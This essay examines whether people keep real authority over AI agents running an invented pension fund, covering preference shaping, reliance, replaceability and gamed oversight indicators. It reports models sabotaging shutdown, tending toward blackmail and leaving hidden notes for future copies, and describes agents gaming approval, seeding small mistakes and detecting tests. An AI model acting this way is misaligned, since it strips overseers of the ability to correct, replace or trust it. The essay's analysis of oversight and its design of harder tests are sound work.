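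However, most people in the study discussed an issue once, for about 15 minutes, whereas the trustees read briefings every week. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. The experimenters also told the AI to persuade people, but the fund's agents may have no such instruction.

### Why "give people what they want" is ambiguous

Agents may shape what people want without being told to, because developers often train AI systems to satisfy people's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that this goal is ill-defined when the system can change those preferences.

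In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob rates the first round at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later round at +100. Three rounds add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings will convert him, even though he would have hated the idea at the start.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to address this problem by judging the result against different preferences, and they find a flaw in each.

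| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is fine if the person ends up approving |
| The person's at the start | The person can never change their mind, or gets a life they come to hate |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help the person to better preferences, and may still steer them |
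| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | The system offers clickbait and loses the person's trust |
| A set that someone judges to be correct | Someone has to choose the set |
| All the preferences the person could come to have, each of which must do at least as well as with no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

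Ratings alone can't distinguish good influence from bad. If Bob's numbers described a boy who hated his early piano lessons and later loved to play, most people would be glad that somebody made him start. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the influence can look desirable when the same mathematics is given a different story. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on their work, argues that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable, so designers need a way to evaluate how preferences change.

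That seems right for the fund, because any competent briefing will change some of what the trustees want. But whoever chooses a row of the table decides which of the trustees' wishes count. If the developer makes that choice when it trains the agents, the trustees have lost some authority before they read any briefing.

### An adviser that gains from reliance

Oberman models an AI adviser that can't do anything except send messages. At any time, the person follows its advice in a fraction ε of her choices and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance in the next round is

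ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how much the latest message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor (1 − ε) means that reliance grows more slowly as it approaches 100%.

The adviser's reward is the person's approval, which depends partly on the message and also rises with her reliance, because people who defer to an adviser question its answers less. Each round, the adviser can send the most useful answer, which doesn't build reliance, or a slightly less useful one that does. The less useful answer gets less approval in that round but raises approval a little in every later round.

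In Oberman's example, the less useful answer lowers approval by 0.1 and, if the person doesn't yet rely on the adviser at all, raises reliance by 0.01. Approval rises one for one with reliance, reliance doesn't fade during a session, and the adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. If the adviser gives the less useful answer in the first round of a 15-round session, the extra approval in the other 14 rounds is worth about 0.097, less than the 0.1 lost. With 16 rounds it is worth about 0.102, so the adviser gains by building reliance. The figures are invented, so the 16-round threshold doesn't apply to real conversations, but the example shows that the same adviser with the same reward can be harmless in short relationships and cultivate dependence in long ones.

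By the same formulas, if the relationship had no end, the adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed it in about 47% of her choices, and then stop. If it valued each round only 1% less than the one before, it would continue until she followed it in about 90% of them.

Oberman measures the person's power by how much she is sure to achieve regardless of what the adviser recommends. In the example, the adviser steers her from a task she values towards one she doesn't, so at 47% reliance she can be sure of only 53% of what she would have achieved alone. If the adviser always recommended what she would have done anyway, she would achieve as much as she would alone, but the amount she could be sure of would still fall by the same amount. Oberman connects this with Pettit's idea of domination.

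Checking at the start that people don't rely much on the adviser doesn't protect them, because the adviser's messages then increase their reliance. Oberman considers two safeguards that might work better. A cap limits reliance to a level that the conversation can't change, which bounds how much of their guarantee the person can lose. The adviser can still gain by building reliance up to that limit. A reset regularly returns reliance to a starting level, for example by wiping the adviser's memory. If resets come often enough, the adviser never gains by building reliance. But resets don't bound the loss, since a trusting person may defer heavily from the first round.

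Neither safeguard recovers what has already been lost through the adviser's steering. Suppose a cap limits the trustees' reliance to a 5% chance of following the agents' advice in each round, and the agents always recommend an investment that the fund could never exit. After 100 rounds, the chance that the fund has bought it is over 99% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

The model leaves out the possibility that the person uses the advice to think of a better plan of her own, or that her unaided skill declines. It represents her reliance with a single number, though real trustees might trust the agents about bonds but not about medical claims. To show that more reliance never gives the person more power, Oberman also has to assume that the adviser can recommend anything she could have done by herself.

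Most importantly for the trustees, the person in the model wants the same things throughout. Oberman leaves changes in wants, which he identifies with Lukes's third kind of power, to future work. The model therefore explains how trustees could lose control while their wishes stay the same. It doesn't show that an adviser would gain from changing those wishes, although Bob's case suggests that an adviser might.

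### What happens in real conversations

There is some evidence that people approve of conversations that could weaken their control. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. AI models rated each conversation's potential to give the user false beliefs, replace the user's value judgments, or take over actions that ought to express the user's values.

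About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had a severe potential for false beliefs, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software development. Users often asked the AI whether they were in the wrong or what to write to a partner, and accepted the answer.

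In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a higher share of positive ratings than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that approval can reward reliance, but it is only a correlation. As Sharma and colleagues say, it could reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

The researchers don't count deference itself as harmful. A user who lets Claude choose a route has lost nothing if it takes her where she wants to go. To find actual harm, they searched for signs such as regret. They found that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations and had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. Some users who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them said things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs.

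The study found no case in which Claude had replaced someone's value judgments, the harm that matters most here. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the method could detect it only if users said so in the same conversation, and people whose values had changed might see nothing to complain about. The AI's ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic. Personal conversations may also be a poor guide to how trustees read investment briefings.

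### Testing for captured preferences

An inspector could ask a trustee whether she is glad that her priorities have changed. If she regrets the change, the inspector has good reason to investigate. Her approval is much less informative, because the influence that changed her priorities may also have changed the standards she judges them by. Someone whom an AI system had led into a conspiracy theory, for example, would thank it for opening his eyes. If 90% of trustees who had learned something valuable would endorse the change, and so would 90% of those whom the agents had captured, the inspector can't use an endorsement to tell the two groups apart.

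Her earlier self isn't a reliable judge either, since she may have joined the board knowing nothing about pensions. But the inspector needs a record of what she wanted then, because people remember their old opinions badly. Before new trustees see any briefing, they could each make 20 hypothetical choices, such as whether to give up half a percentage point of annual return to keep a year's worth of pension payments in cash. Someone outside the fund should write the questions and keep the answers. The trustees could answer the same questions again each year.

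The inspector also needs a comparison group, because the trustees' views could have changed for reasons other than the agents. Five trustees are too few to divide, but the inspector could recruit 200 trustees from other funds. Half of them, chosen at random, would read the agents' briefings for three months, while the rest worked from original documents with a human analyst. Suppose 60% of each group want a large cash reserve at the start, and three months later 35% of those who read the briefings still do, compared with 55% of the others. The briefings would then have reduced support for cash by about 20 percentage points, give or take 14, compared with the analyst's help.

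The comparison group in Hackenburg and colleagues' study also talked to an AI, so the study measures the effect of an AI trying to persuade people, not the effect of using AI at all. A comparison group without AI influence may become hard to find as analysts and newspapers rely on the same models. What people want without AI is only a baseline for measuring the agents' influence. It isn't necessarily better or more their own, since human analysts influence them too.

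To learn what kind of influence it is, the inspector could have the agents write two equally polished briefings, one for cash and one for shares, and give each trustee one at random. If the trustees come to want whichever policy their briefing favored, the agents could make the board want either one. The inspector should then give each group the other's briefing and the original documents. Trustees who had weighed the reasons should move closer together once they all have the same evidence, though they may still disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

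Delayed reconsideration is the simplest test to use in ordinary business. The trustees would vote on a large, irreversible investment, spend a month without briefings about it, and vote again after discussing it among themselves. If their enthusiasm fades as opinions did in the persuasion study, much of it may be gone by the second vote. Fading doesn't prove manipulation, because people also forget good arguments. A captured preference could also survive the month. But the fund has good reason to check whether the trustees still want the investment before tying up its money for 12 years.

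All these tests are easier to pass if the change is slow. Suppose the agents move the trustees' priorities by three points a year, and the inspector compares each year's answers only with the previous year's. No single change would stand out, but after ten years the trustees would have moved 30 points. The agents could also influence new trustees before anyone records their preferences, perhaps through a welcome pack. The inspector should collect each new trustee's answers before the agents have any contact with them, and always compare later answers with that record.

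## Whether the agents can be replaced

The pension fund's trustees can't follow most of what the agents do, and the agents may have shaped what the trustees want. The trustees might still keep control if they could dismiss the agents and use something else. Similarly, a homeowner who knows nothing about wiring can hold an electrician to a decent standard if she notices when the lights fail and can hire another.

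### What dismissal can do

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this power in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Customers of a firm that is getting worse can complain, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Exit takes less knowledge than reviewing decisions, because people can leave without knowing what went wrong or how to fix it.

But exit puts pressure on a firm only if losing customers hurts it. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained most loudly switched to lorries, and the railway could do without their money because the government covered its losses. An AI developer with thousands of customers might barely notice the loss of one pension fund. Hirschman also described customers who move back and forth between firms whose products all have the same fault. Each firm gains about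 as many customers as it loses, so none has much reason to fix the fault.

Elections use the same power. In a 1986 model by the political scientist John Ferejohn, voters can't observe what a politician does, so they re-elect him if results reach a certain standard and otherwise remove him. All the politicians in the model are alike, so the next one is no better, but the threat of removal works because whoever is in office wants to stay. In 2011, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found evidence of this effect in Brazil, where mayors in their first term, who could stand again, misappropriated about 27% less federal money than mayors in their second and last term.

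AI agents may not care about keeping their position. If they don't, the trustees gain from dismissing them only if the successor is better, although the threat of dismissal could still influence the developer, who wants the fund's business. If the agents do care, the threat might improve their behaviour but would also give them a motive to prevent their removal. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down and an Anthropic model tended to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. The test situations were artificial, so they are weak evidence about how often a working agent would resist. An agent can also be hard to replace even if it doesn't resist, for instance if nobody else knows how the fund has been applying its 1987 pension rules.

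The trustees also need to be able to judge the agents' performance, which is much easier for benefit rulings than for a toll road. Even if they are sure the agents are doing badly, they need a replacement and a changeover that the fund's members can tolerate.

### What counts as a replacement

"Replacing the agents" could mean restarting them as fresh copies of the same model, moving to the same supplier's next model, moving to another supplier, or going back to human staff. An inspector can compare these with four measurements:

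- how many days pass between the decision to dismiss and the successor's taking over all the work;
- what share of the fund's functions nobody performs in the meantime;
- the one-off cost as a share of the fund's yearly running budget;
- how many past cases the successor decides differently.

For the last measurement, the inspector gives the present agents and the successor the same 500 cases. If they disagree on 12%, the margin of error is about 3 points. The results for the fund might look like this:

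| Replacement | Days | Functions lost | Cost | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copies of the same model | 1 | 0% | under 0.1% | 1% |
| The supplier's next model | 7 | 2% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Another supplier's model | 60 | 15% | 6% | 12% |
| Human staff | 400 | 60% | 45% | 20% |

These figures are invented, but it is plausible that the quickest and cheapest replacements change the least. A fund that said it could replace its agents overnight might be right if it meant with fresh copies, but those copies would make nearly all the same decisions. Even fresh copies may inherit something from their predecessors. Hadfield and Koh mention a test in which Claude, expecting to lose its memory, tried to leave hidden notes for future copies of itself.

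A large difference isn't enough either, since a successor that decided by coin toss would differ greatly. Suppose the trustees want to dismiss the agents for refusing too many back injury claims, and an independent panel identifies 100 wrong refusals. If the supplier's next model repeats 90 of them, the trustees would gain little by switching. Another supplier's model might well repeat many of them too, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

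The average share of functions lost can also mislead. The fund can bear losing 15% of its functions for 60 days if they are tasks like renegotiating cleaning contracts, but not if they include paying pensions.

The cost of switching determines how badly the agents can perform before it makes sense to dismiss them. If moving to another supplier has a one-off cost of 6% of the budget and the successor would serve for three years, the cost is 2% a year. The trustees would lose money by switching unless the present agents were worse than the successor by more than that. If human staff were the only alternative, the agents could be worse by 15% of the budget a year before dismissal saved money, even without counting salaries. The developer could also raise its price by a similar amount. The trustees have the same right to dismiss in both cases, but it constrains the agents much less when switching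 is expensive, just as a veto is weaker when the fallback outcome is worse.

### Withdrawing GPT-4o and Claude

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it returned that month. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

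Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its removal by six months, though the model itself did nothing to resist. The fund's staff or trustees might defend their agents in the same way. OpenAI kept real authority over the model, since it eventually carried out the removal. The users had influence because they could complain and cancel their subscriptions, but they had no say in the original decision. The trustees are in the users' position rather than OpenAI's, so a supplier could withdraw agents that the trustees had spent a year testing and replace them with others they knew nothing about.

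In 2026 the US government tried to replace Anthropic as a supplier, when its Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology* reports that on 27 February the president told every agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to do so.

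Some civilian agencies moved quickly to drop Claude. The health department, which had given it to staff only in December, emailed them that it was being disabled, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The armed forces found this much harder. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that a memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Claude, with exemptions only for critical work where "no viable alternative exists". Eleven days later, a senior official said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

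In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. He said this included everything on Maven, the military's main intelligence platform, which had switched months before. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) quotes him as saying that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. But a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, cites several people who described Claude as part of Maven and said the military was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran.

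On 5 October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's AI. That was 220 days after the president's order and more than five weeks past the deadline. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* carries a similar announcement, but it too relies on the department's word. Nobody has officially explained the delay. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that Claude was deeply integrated into Maven and that such systems are "not just plug and play".

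The Pentagon therefore spent seven months, some of them at war, using a model it had declared a security risk. It could dismiss the supplier, but not quickly. Conditions were also fairly good for a changeover. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* notes that Anthropic had promised to help with a smooth transition. A bankrupt supplier would have offered no such help. The Pentagon was also moving to other AI companies rather than trying to manage without AI.

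The Pentagon also feared that the supplier might leave first. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court upheld the blacklisting by two votes to one in September, and that the majority took seriously the prospect of constrained models shutting down during an operation. An institution that can't manage without its agents has to worry about losing them as well as dismissing them.

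### Planned and rehearsed exits

EU law already requires financial firms to prepare for leaving a supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and workplace pension providers (Osborne Clarke, 2025). The smallest of these are exempt. If the invented fund fell under the Act, a contract for agents that decide benefits and place trades would probably count as supporting the fund's critical functions.

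Under the text reproduced by the website Springlex (2022), a firm must be able to leave such a contract without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its clients. It must also identify alternatives and keep documented, "sufficiently tested" exit plans. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) also requires firms to keep enough skill and knowledge in-house to oversee their suppliers, and to consider how much they depend on a few suppliers and how easily another could take over. According to the Commission's summary, a later article requires a separate exit plan for each contract, with periodic reviews and tests.

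These duties match much of the replacement test, and the fund would benefit from adopting them even if the Act didn't apply. But the Act is designed for continuity, so its ideal exit is one that clients never notice. Trustees who dismiss the agents for making bad decisions want the decisions to change, yet a successor that repeated every wrong refusal could fully satisfy the Act. Firms must also keep the skill to oversee a supplier, but that is less than the skill needed to do the supplier's work.

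The word "sufficiently" allows tests that consist of a meeting and a checklist. Suppose a plan has 40 steps, such as transferring the members' records and giving the new supplier access to the bank, and each step has a 98% chance of working as written. The chance that all 40 work is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. People reading the plan may find every step convincing and still not know which one will fail.

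In a rehearsal, the fund would move real work to the successor. It could hand over a tenth of its functions for a month each quarter, covering all of them in two and a half years. The present agents should lose access to those functions for the month, or they might fill the gaps without anyone noticing. The inspector would then compare the time taken, losses and costs with the plan's estimates. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline was a plan of this kind, but nobody had rehearsed it.

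### Whether people could take over

If every available model has the same fault, human staff may be the only useful replacement. Their ability to do the work depends partly on whether people lose skills when AI helps them.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths. They looked at 1,443 procedures done without the system, comparing those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the share of procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage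 points.

The review found no other direct evidence of this kind of skill loss. Nobody assigned procedures to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the season may have made a difference.

By contrast, a Norwegian trial found that neither experienced nor less experienced doctors got significantly worse at detecting growths after an AI system was removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the system. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before they had the system and 27.2% after its removal.

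The two studies may not conflict. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is also compatible with a fall of about 5 points, and the AI hadn't helped those doctors find more growths, so they may never have relied on it. When the Polish doctors worked without the system, they still had it for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had lost it entirely. Perhaps people are less alert when the help they are used to is only temporarily absent.

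Neither study tested a loss of practice as severe as the fund could face. All these doctors kept doing colonoscopies themselves, whereas the fund's staff might not decide any claims for ten years, and most of those who knew how would leave. Airlines have a similar problem with autopilots and encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to keep their skills, as The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* points out. The fund could have staff decide 20 claims a week without the agents. At 75 minutes each, this would take 25 hours a week, less than one full-time job. The inspector could track how often the staff were right.

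### Irreplaceable people and the cost of turnover

One might object that organisations have always depended on people they couldn't replace, without anyone doing anything wrong. If the only engineer who understands a company's payroll system objects to a change, her managers will probably drop it, but we wouldn't call the managers figureheads.

But they do have less real authority over the payroll, no matter whose fault that is. In 1964, the sociologist Michel Crozier described such a case in French state tobacco factories. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so everyone else had to humour them, and they had made the blueprints and repair instructions disappear. Their power was limited to repairs, but agents that run an entire fund could have the same kind of power over all of it.

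Even if the trustees couldn't replace an agent, they would remain in control for as long as it obeyed them. A belief that someone is irreplaceable can also be wrong. Otto von Bismarck often got his way with the German emperor Wilhelm I by offering to resign, because Wilhelm thought he couldn't manage without him. In 1890 Wilhelm's grandson dismissed Bismarck, and the government carried on. The trustees might similarly be deferring to agents they could replace, which is another reason to rehearse.

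A better objection is that frequent replacement makes the work worse. Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco reported in 2022 that when a new party won the mayor's office in a Brazilian town, it replaced many school staff, and pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. Agents that have worked at the fund for years may also have information that a successor would have to acquire. And a developer that expects to lose the contract has little reason to adapt its agents to the fund.

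The trustees need to be able to replace the agents, even if they rarely do, and keeping that ability also costs money. Suppose they pay a second supplier 1% of the budget each year to handle a share of the work, and this lowers the cost of a full switch from 6% of the budget to 2%. Spread over three years, replacing the agents would then save money once they were worse by more than 0.7% of the budget a year, instead of 2%. Financially, the arrangement pays for itself only if the agents or their developer would otherwise have taken advantage of most of that difference. Trustees who adopt it anyway are paying for control, which may be reasonable when people's retirement depends on the fund.

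### Faking replaceability

A fund can most easily fake replaceability by writing a plan that nobody could carry out. The plan might name a successor that has never agreed to take the work, or rely on staff who have retired. If the agents drafted the plan, they may have left out information that only they have. The inspector should call the successor and ask how many claims it could process next month.

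A fund can also appear to have several suppliers when it has only one. Suppose it hires one firm for benefits, another for trading and a third as a reserve, and all three rent the same model. Dismissing any of them would change little, and the fund could lose all three at once. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns of a similar risk after the ruling against Anthropic, since contractors whose products rely on Anthropic's models now face disruption to their government work. DORA's detailed rules extend to subcontractors for this reason. The inspector should find out which model each supplier uses and ask again whenever a contract changes, because a reserve supplier could switch to the incumbent's model without telling the fund.

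As with the veto drills, a rehearsal that covers only easy work, such as printing letters, is little evidence that the agents handling medical claims could be replaced. The inspector should pick the functions to rehearse at random, include at least one that members would miss within a week, and give the agents no warning.

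## How indicators of human authority are gamed

An approval rate is easy to change without changing who is in control. If the pension fund's regulator required the trustees to override at least 5% of the agents' decisions, or 100 a week, the trustees could meet the requirement by switching printers for 100 batches of letters.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975. Writing about monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Before the regulator set its target, boards that read carefully may well have overridden more decisions, so the override rate was some evidence of careful reading.

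The psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law in the 1970s and added that using an indicator to make decisions also corrupts the activity it measures. One of his examples came from American police forces under pressure to solve a higher proportion of crimes. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed many of these confessions were false. At the fund, 100 pointless overrides at five minutes each would take up a sixth of the trustees' 50 hours.

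### Four ways an indicator fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect, in which optimising a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal, destroys the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal.

Regressional effects occur even when no one cheats. A score depends partly on luck, so choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. Suppose an inspector plants 20 flawed proposals at each of several hundred funds, and boards catch 30% of them on average. If boards' true catch rates typically differ from that average by 10 percentage points, and luck in so short a test typically shifts a score by about another 10, a board that catches 60% probably has a true rate of around 45%.

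A higher score is usually a better sign than a lower one, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this can fail. The paper writes a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the Goodhart effect is very weak. But if extreme errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), M and G are negatively correlated among the highest scores. Refusal counts might behave this way. Careful boards might refuse up to 500 proposals a year, while a board with a standing order to reject the first version of every contract might refuse 20,000. A regulator that rewarded the highest counts would then reward boards that reject contracts without reading them.

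In an extremal effect, a relationship that holds over the usual range no longer holds outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it can handle. Among boards that spend between one and ten minutes on each proposal, those that spend longer might catch more errors. But if a board with 2,000 proposals a week reports spending three hours on each, the figure probably includes time when files were left open overnight.

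A causal effect results from the regulator's own intervention. Trustees who read carefully tend to write comments and catch errors, so comments are some evidence that they will catch errors. If the regulator has the software require a comment before every approval, trustees will write 2,000 comments a week but may read no more than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how the same could happen in AI training. If longer answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long, a model trained on a score that rewards length will write longer answers that are no better.

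Adversarial effects involve someone whose aims differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a "cobra effect" when the regulator's own incentive leads people to game the measure. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The trustees' 100 changes of printer are a cobra effect. The agents could also exploit the target by supplying 100 obviously flawed contracts in the week they wanted a toll road approved.

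*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says that the models it studied in 2022 were probably not capable of deliberately manipulating a measure, but that later ones plausibly would be.

### Potemkin oversight

Potemkin oversight looks effective to an inspector but isn't. It is named after Prince Grigory Potemkin, who supposedly put up sham villages to impress Catherine the Great on her journey to Crimea in 1787, though historians doubt the story. The name suggests deliberate fraud, but Potemkin oversight can occur without it.

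*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains how honest people can produce ceremonial authority. Laws, professions and public opinion establish what a proper organisation should have, such as a personnel department. An organisation that adopts these things gains legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve its work. But general rules often fit particular cases badly, so following them strictly can get in the way. The organisation therefore keeps the official structure while its staff work differently, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Close inspection would expose the gap, so managers keep inspections rare and ceremonial, and the organisation avoids collecting data that could reveal it, as when hospitals try to ignore their cure rates.

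The same could happen at the fund. Because the law requires human approval, managers introduce an approval screen, a training certificate and an oversight committee. They then find that trustees who read every proposal delay pension payments. Experienced staff show new trustees how to approve 100 proposals at once, and everyone is relieved when the payments go out on time. Nobody has lied, and an inspector who asks for the certificate will find it in order. Meyer and Rowan observe that outside bodies, including boards of trustees, often accept such credentials at face value.

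They call the confidence that sustains this arrangement "in no way fraudulent", because people who believe in the structure also work hard behind the scenes to make things go well. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations perform worse overall. That neutrality seems reasonable for a school, where teachers do the informal work. At the fund, the agents do that work, so decoupling leaves the decisions to them.

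The paper proposes hypotheses without testing them. It suggests that ceremony is more likely where results are hard to judge. A car, for example, is much easier to inspect than an education. Human authority is also hard to inspect, so we should probably expect a good deal of ceremony around it.

Audits can become ceremonial too. In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power (1999) calls them "rituals of verification". He argues that people expect more from audits than they can deliver, and that audits often have harmful side effects because they impose their own values on the organisations they audit.

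Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, asks why auditing keeps expanding despite such criticism. Part of his answer is that organisations change themselves to become easy to audit. Staff come to treat the resulting figures as facts because they produce them repeatedly, even when they know the figures distort their work. At the fund, a log of every file a trustee opened would be easy to audit, but it wouldn't show that anyone understood the files. A legal commentary published by Mondaq makes the same complaint about organisations that mistake logging everything their AI agents do for oversight.

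Power doesn't think auditing is always harmful, because recording something can make people take it seriously. Trustees who had to report how many questions they added to the agenda might begin to wonder why they never added any.

### Who does the faking

The fund, its trustees and its agents may all game an indicator, for different reasons. The fund wants to keep its licence, so its managers might schedule an inspection for a quiet week. A trustee wants to look diligent without being blamed for delays. According to Mondaq, colleagues think people who won't approve what they don't understand create friction. The trustee may therefore prefer quick, visible objections, such as correcting a date.

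Agents trained on approval don't need any such motive. If trustees who find a mistake feel they have done their job and approve the rest, training could teach agents to leave one small mistake in each proposal, just as it could teach them to write smooth summaries.

These three kinds of gaming can reinforce each other even if no one coordinates them or sets out to deceive the regulator. The fund adopts a target of 100 overrides, the trustees look for easy ones, and the agents learn to supply them.

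The remedies also differ. Fines may deter the fund's managers, and testing a trustee with flaws she can't predict may reveal whether she reads. But if the developer trains the agents on the results of those tests, the agents may just learn to pass them, so the developer should keep the results out of training.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that behaved differently when tested. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes how software in the cars detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The agency's first notice, in September 2015, covered cars going back to model year 2009.

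The official test measured exhaust accurately, but it followed a set driving pattern in a laboratory, so software could recognise the test. Regulators uncovered the software only after researchers at West Virginia University did an independent analysis, as Automotive Fleet reported. The researchers had measured exhaust from cars on the road. A week after its notice, the EPA wrote to tell manufacturers it was adding tests to look for such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

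Some AI models also show awareness of being tested. Someone had to write Volkswagen's cheating software, but an agent could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, if its training rewarded good behaviour mainly in test-like situations. The fund's inspector would also have a harder job than the researchers who measured Volkswagen's exhaust, because no instrument measures authority as directly.

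### What better indicators cost

For each criterion, the table lists a common indicator, the cheapest way to fake it, and a version that is harder to fake. The costs are rough estimates for the invented fund.

| Criterion | Usual indicator | Cheapest fake | Harder to fake | Cost of the harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes depend on human choices | Share of votes the agents carry out | Vote for what the agents would do anyway | Coin-toss votes in a simulated fund | Building a realistic simulation and keeping it current |
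| Working veto | Number of refusals | Refuse printing contracts | Surprise refusals of investment policies | Lost returns when the policy was good |
| Understanding | Trustees' own explanations | Paraphrase the agents' summary | Flawed proposals planted by an outsider | Trustees' time, and the risk that a flawed proposal goes through |
| Time to review | Hours per decision | Bundle decisions together | Comparison with the time independent reviewers need | About 50 hours of outside work for 40 decisions |
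| Independent information | Number of separate reports | Draw them all from one database | Planted facts that embarrass the agents | Paying people to plant them, and misleading honest staff |
| Control of means as well as ends | Written goals and limits | Write goals that any plan would satisfy | Asking reviewers to spot unwelcome plans from the goals alone | A few hours from each trustee, and a panel of reviewers |
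| Uncaptured preferences | Trustees' approval of how their views changed | None needed, since captured trustees approve sincerely | Comparison with trustees who haven't read the briefings | Some 200 outside trustees for three months |
| Ability to replace the agents | Written exit plan | Name a successor that never agreed | Handing randomly chosen work to the successor | A second supplier, perhaps 1% of the budget a year |

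The fund probably couldn't afford all eight harder versions every year. The regulator could instead pick two at random each year without announcing which, so the fund would have to be ready for any of them.

Random timing helps for a similar reason. Suppose the fund's standards slip in 10 weeks of the year. Its managers can make sure that four announced inspections miss all of those weeks, but four inspections in randomly chosen weeks would have a 59% chance of including at least one of them. Random timing wouldn't have caught Volkswagen, because its software detected the test, so the test also has to look like ordinary work.

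Someone outside the fund should run the test. Around 1970, schools in Texarkana, in the United States, hired contractors whose pay depended on how much pupils' test scores improved. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test, and an outside evaluator discovered this.

Inspectors should also measure outcomes, not just procedures. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and want people to verify an agent's success with evidence other than the model's own account. But people can game outcome measures too. Soviet factories made large nails to meet targets for total weight and small nails to meet targets for quantity. The measured outcome therefore has to be close to what people want. For example, a fund's total exposure to mining is a closer measure than its purchases from one mining company.

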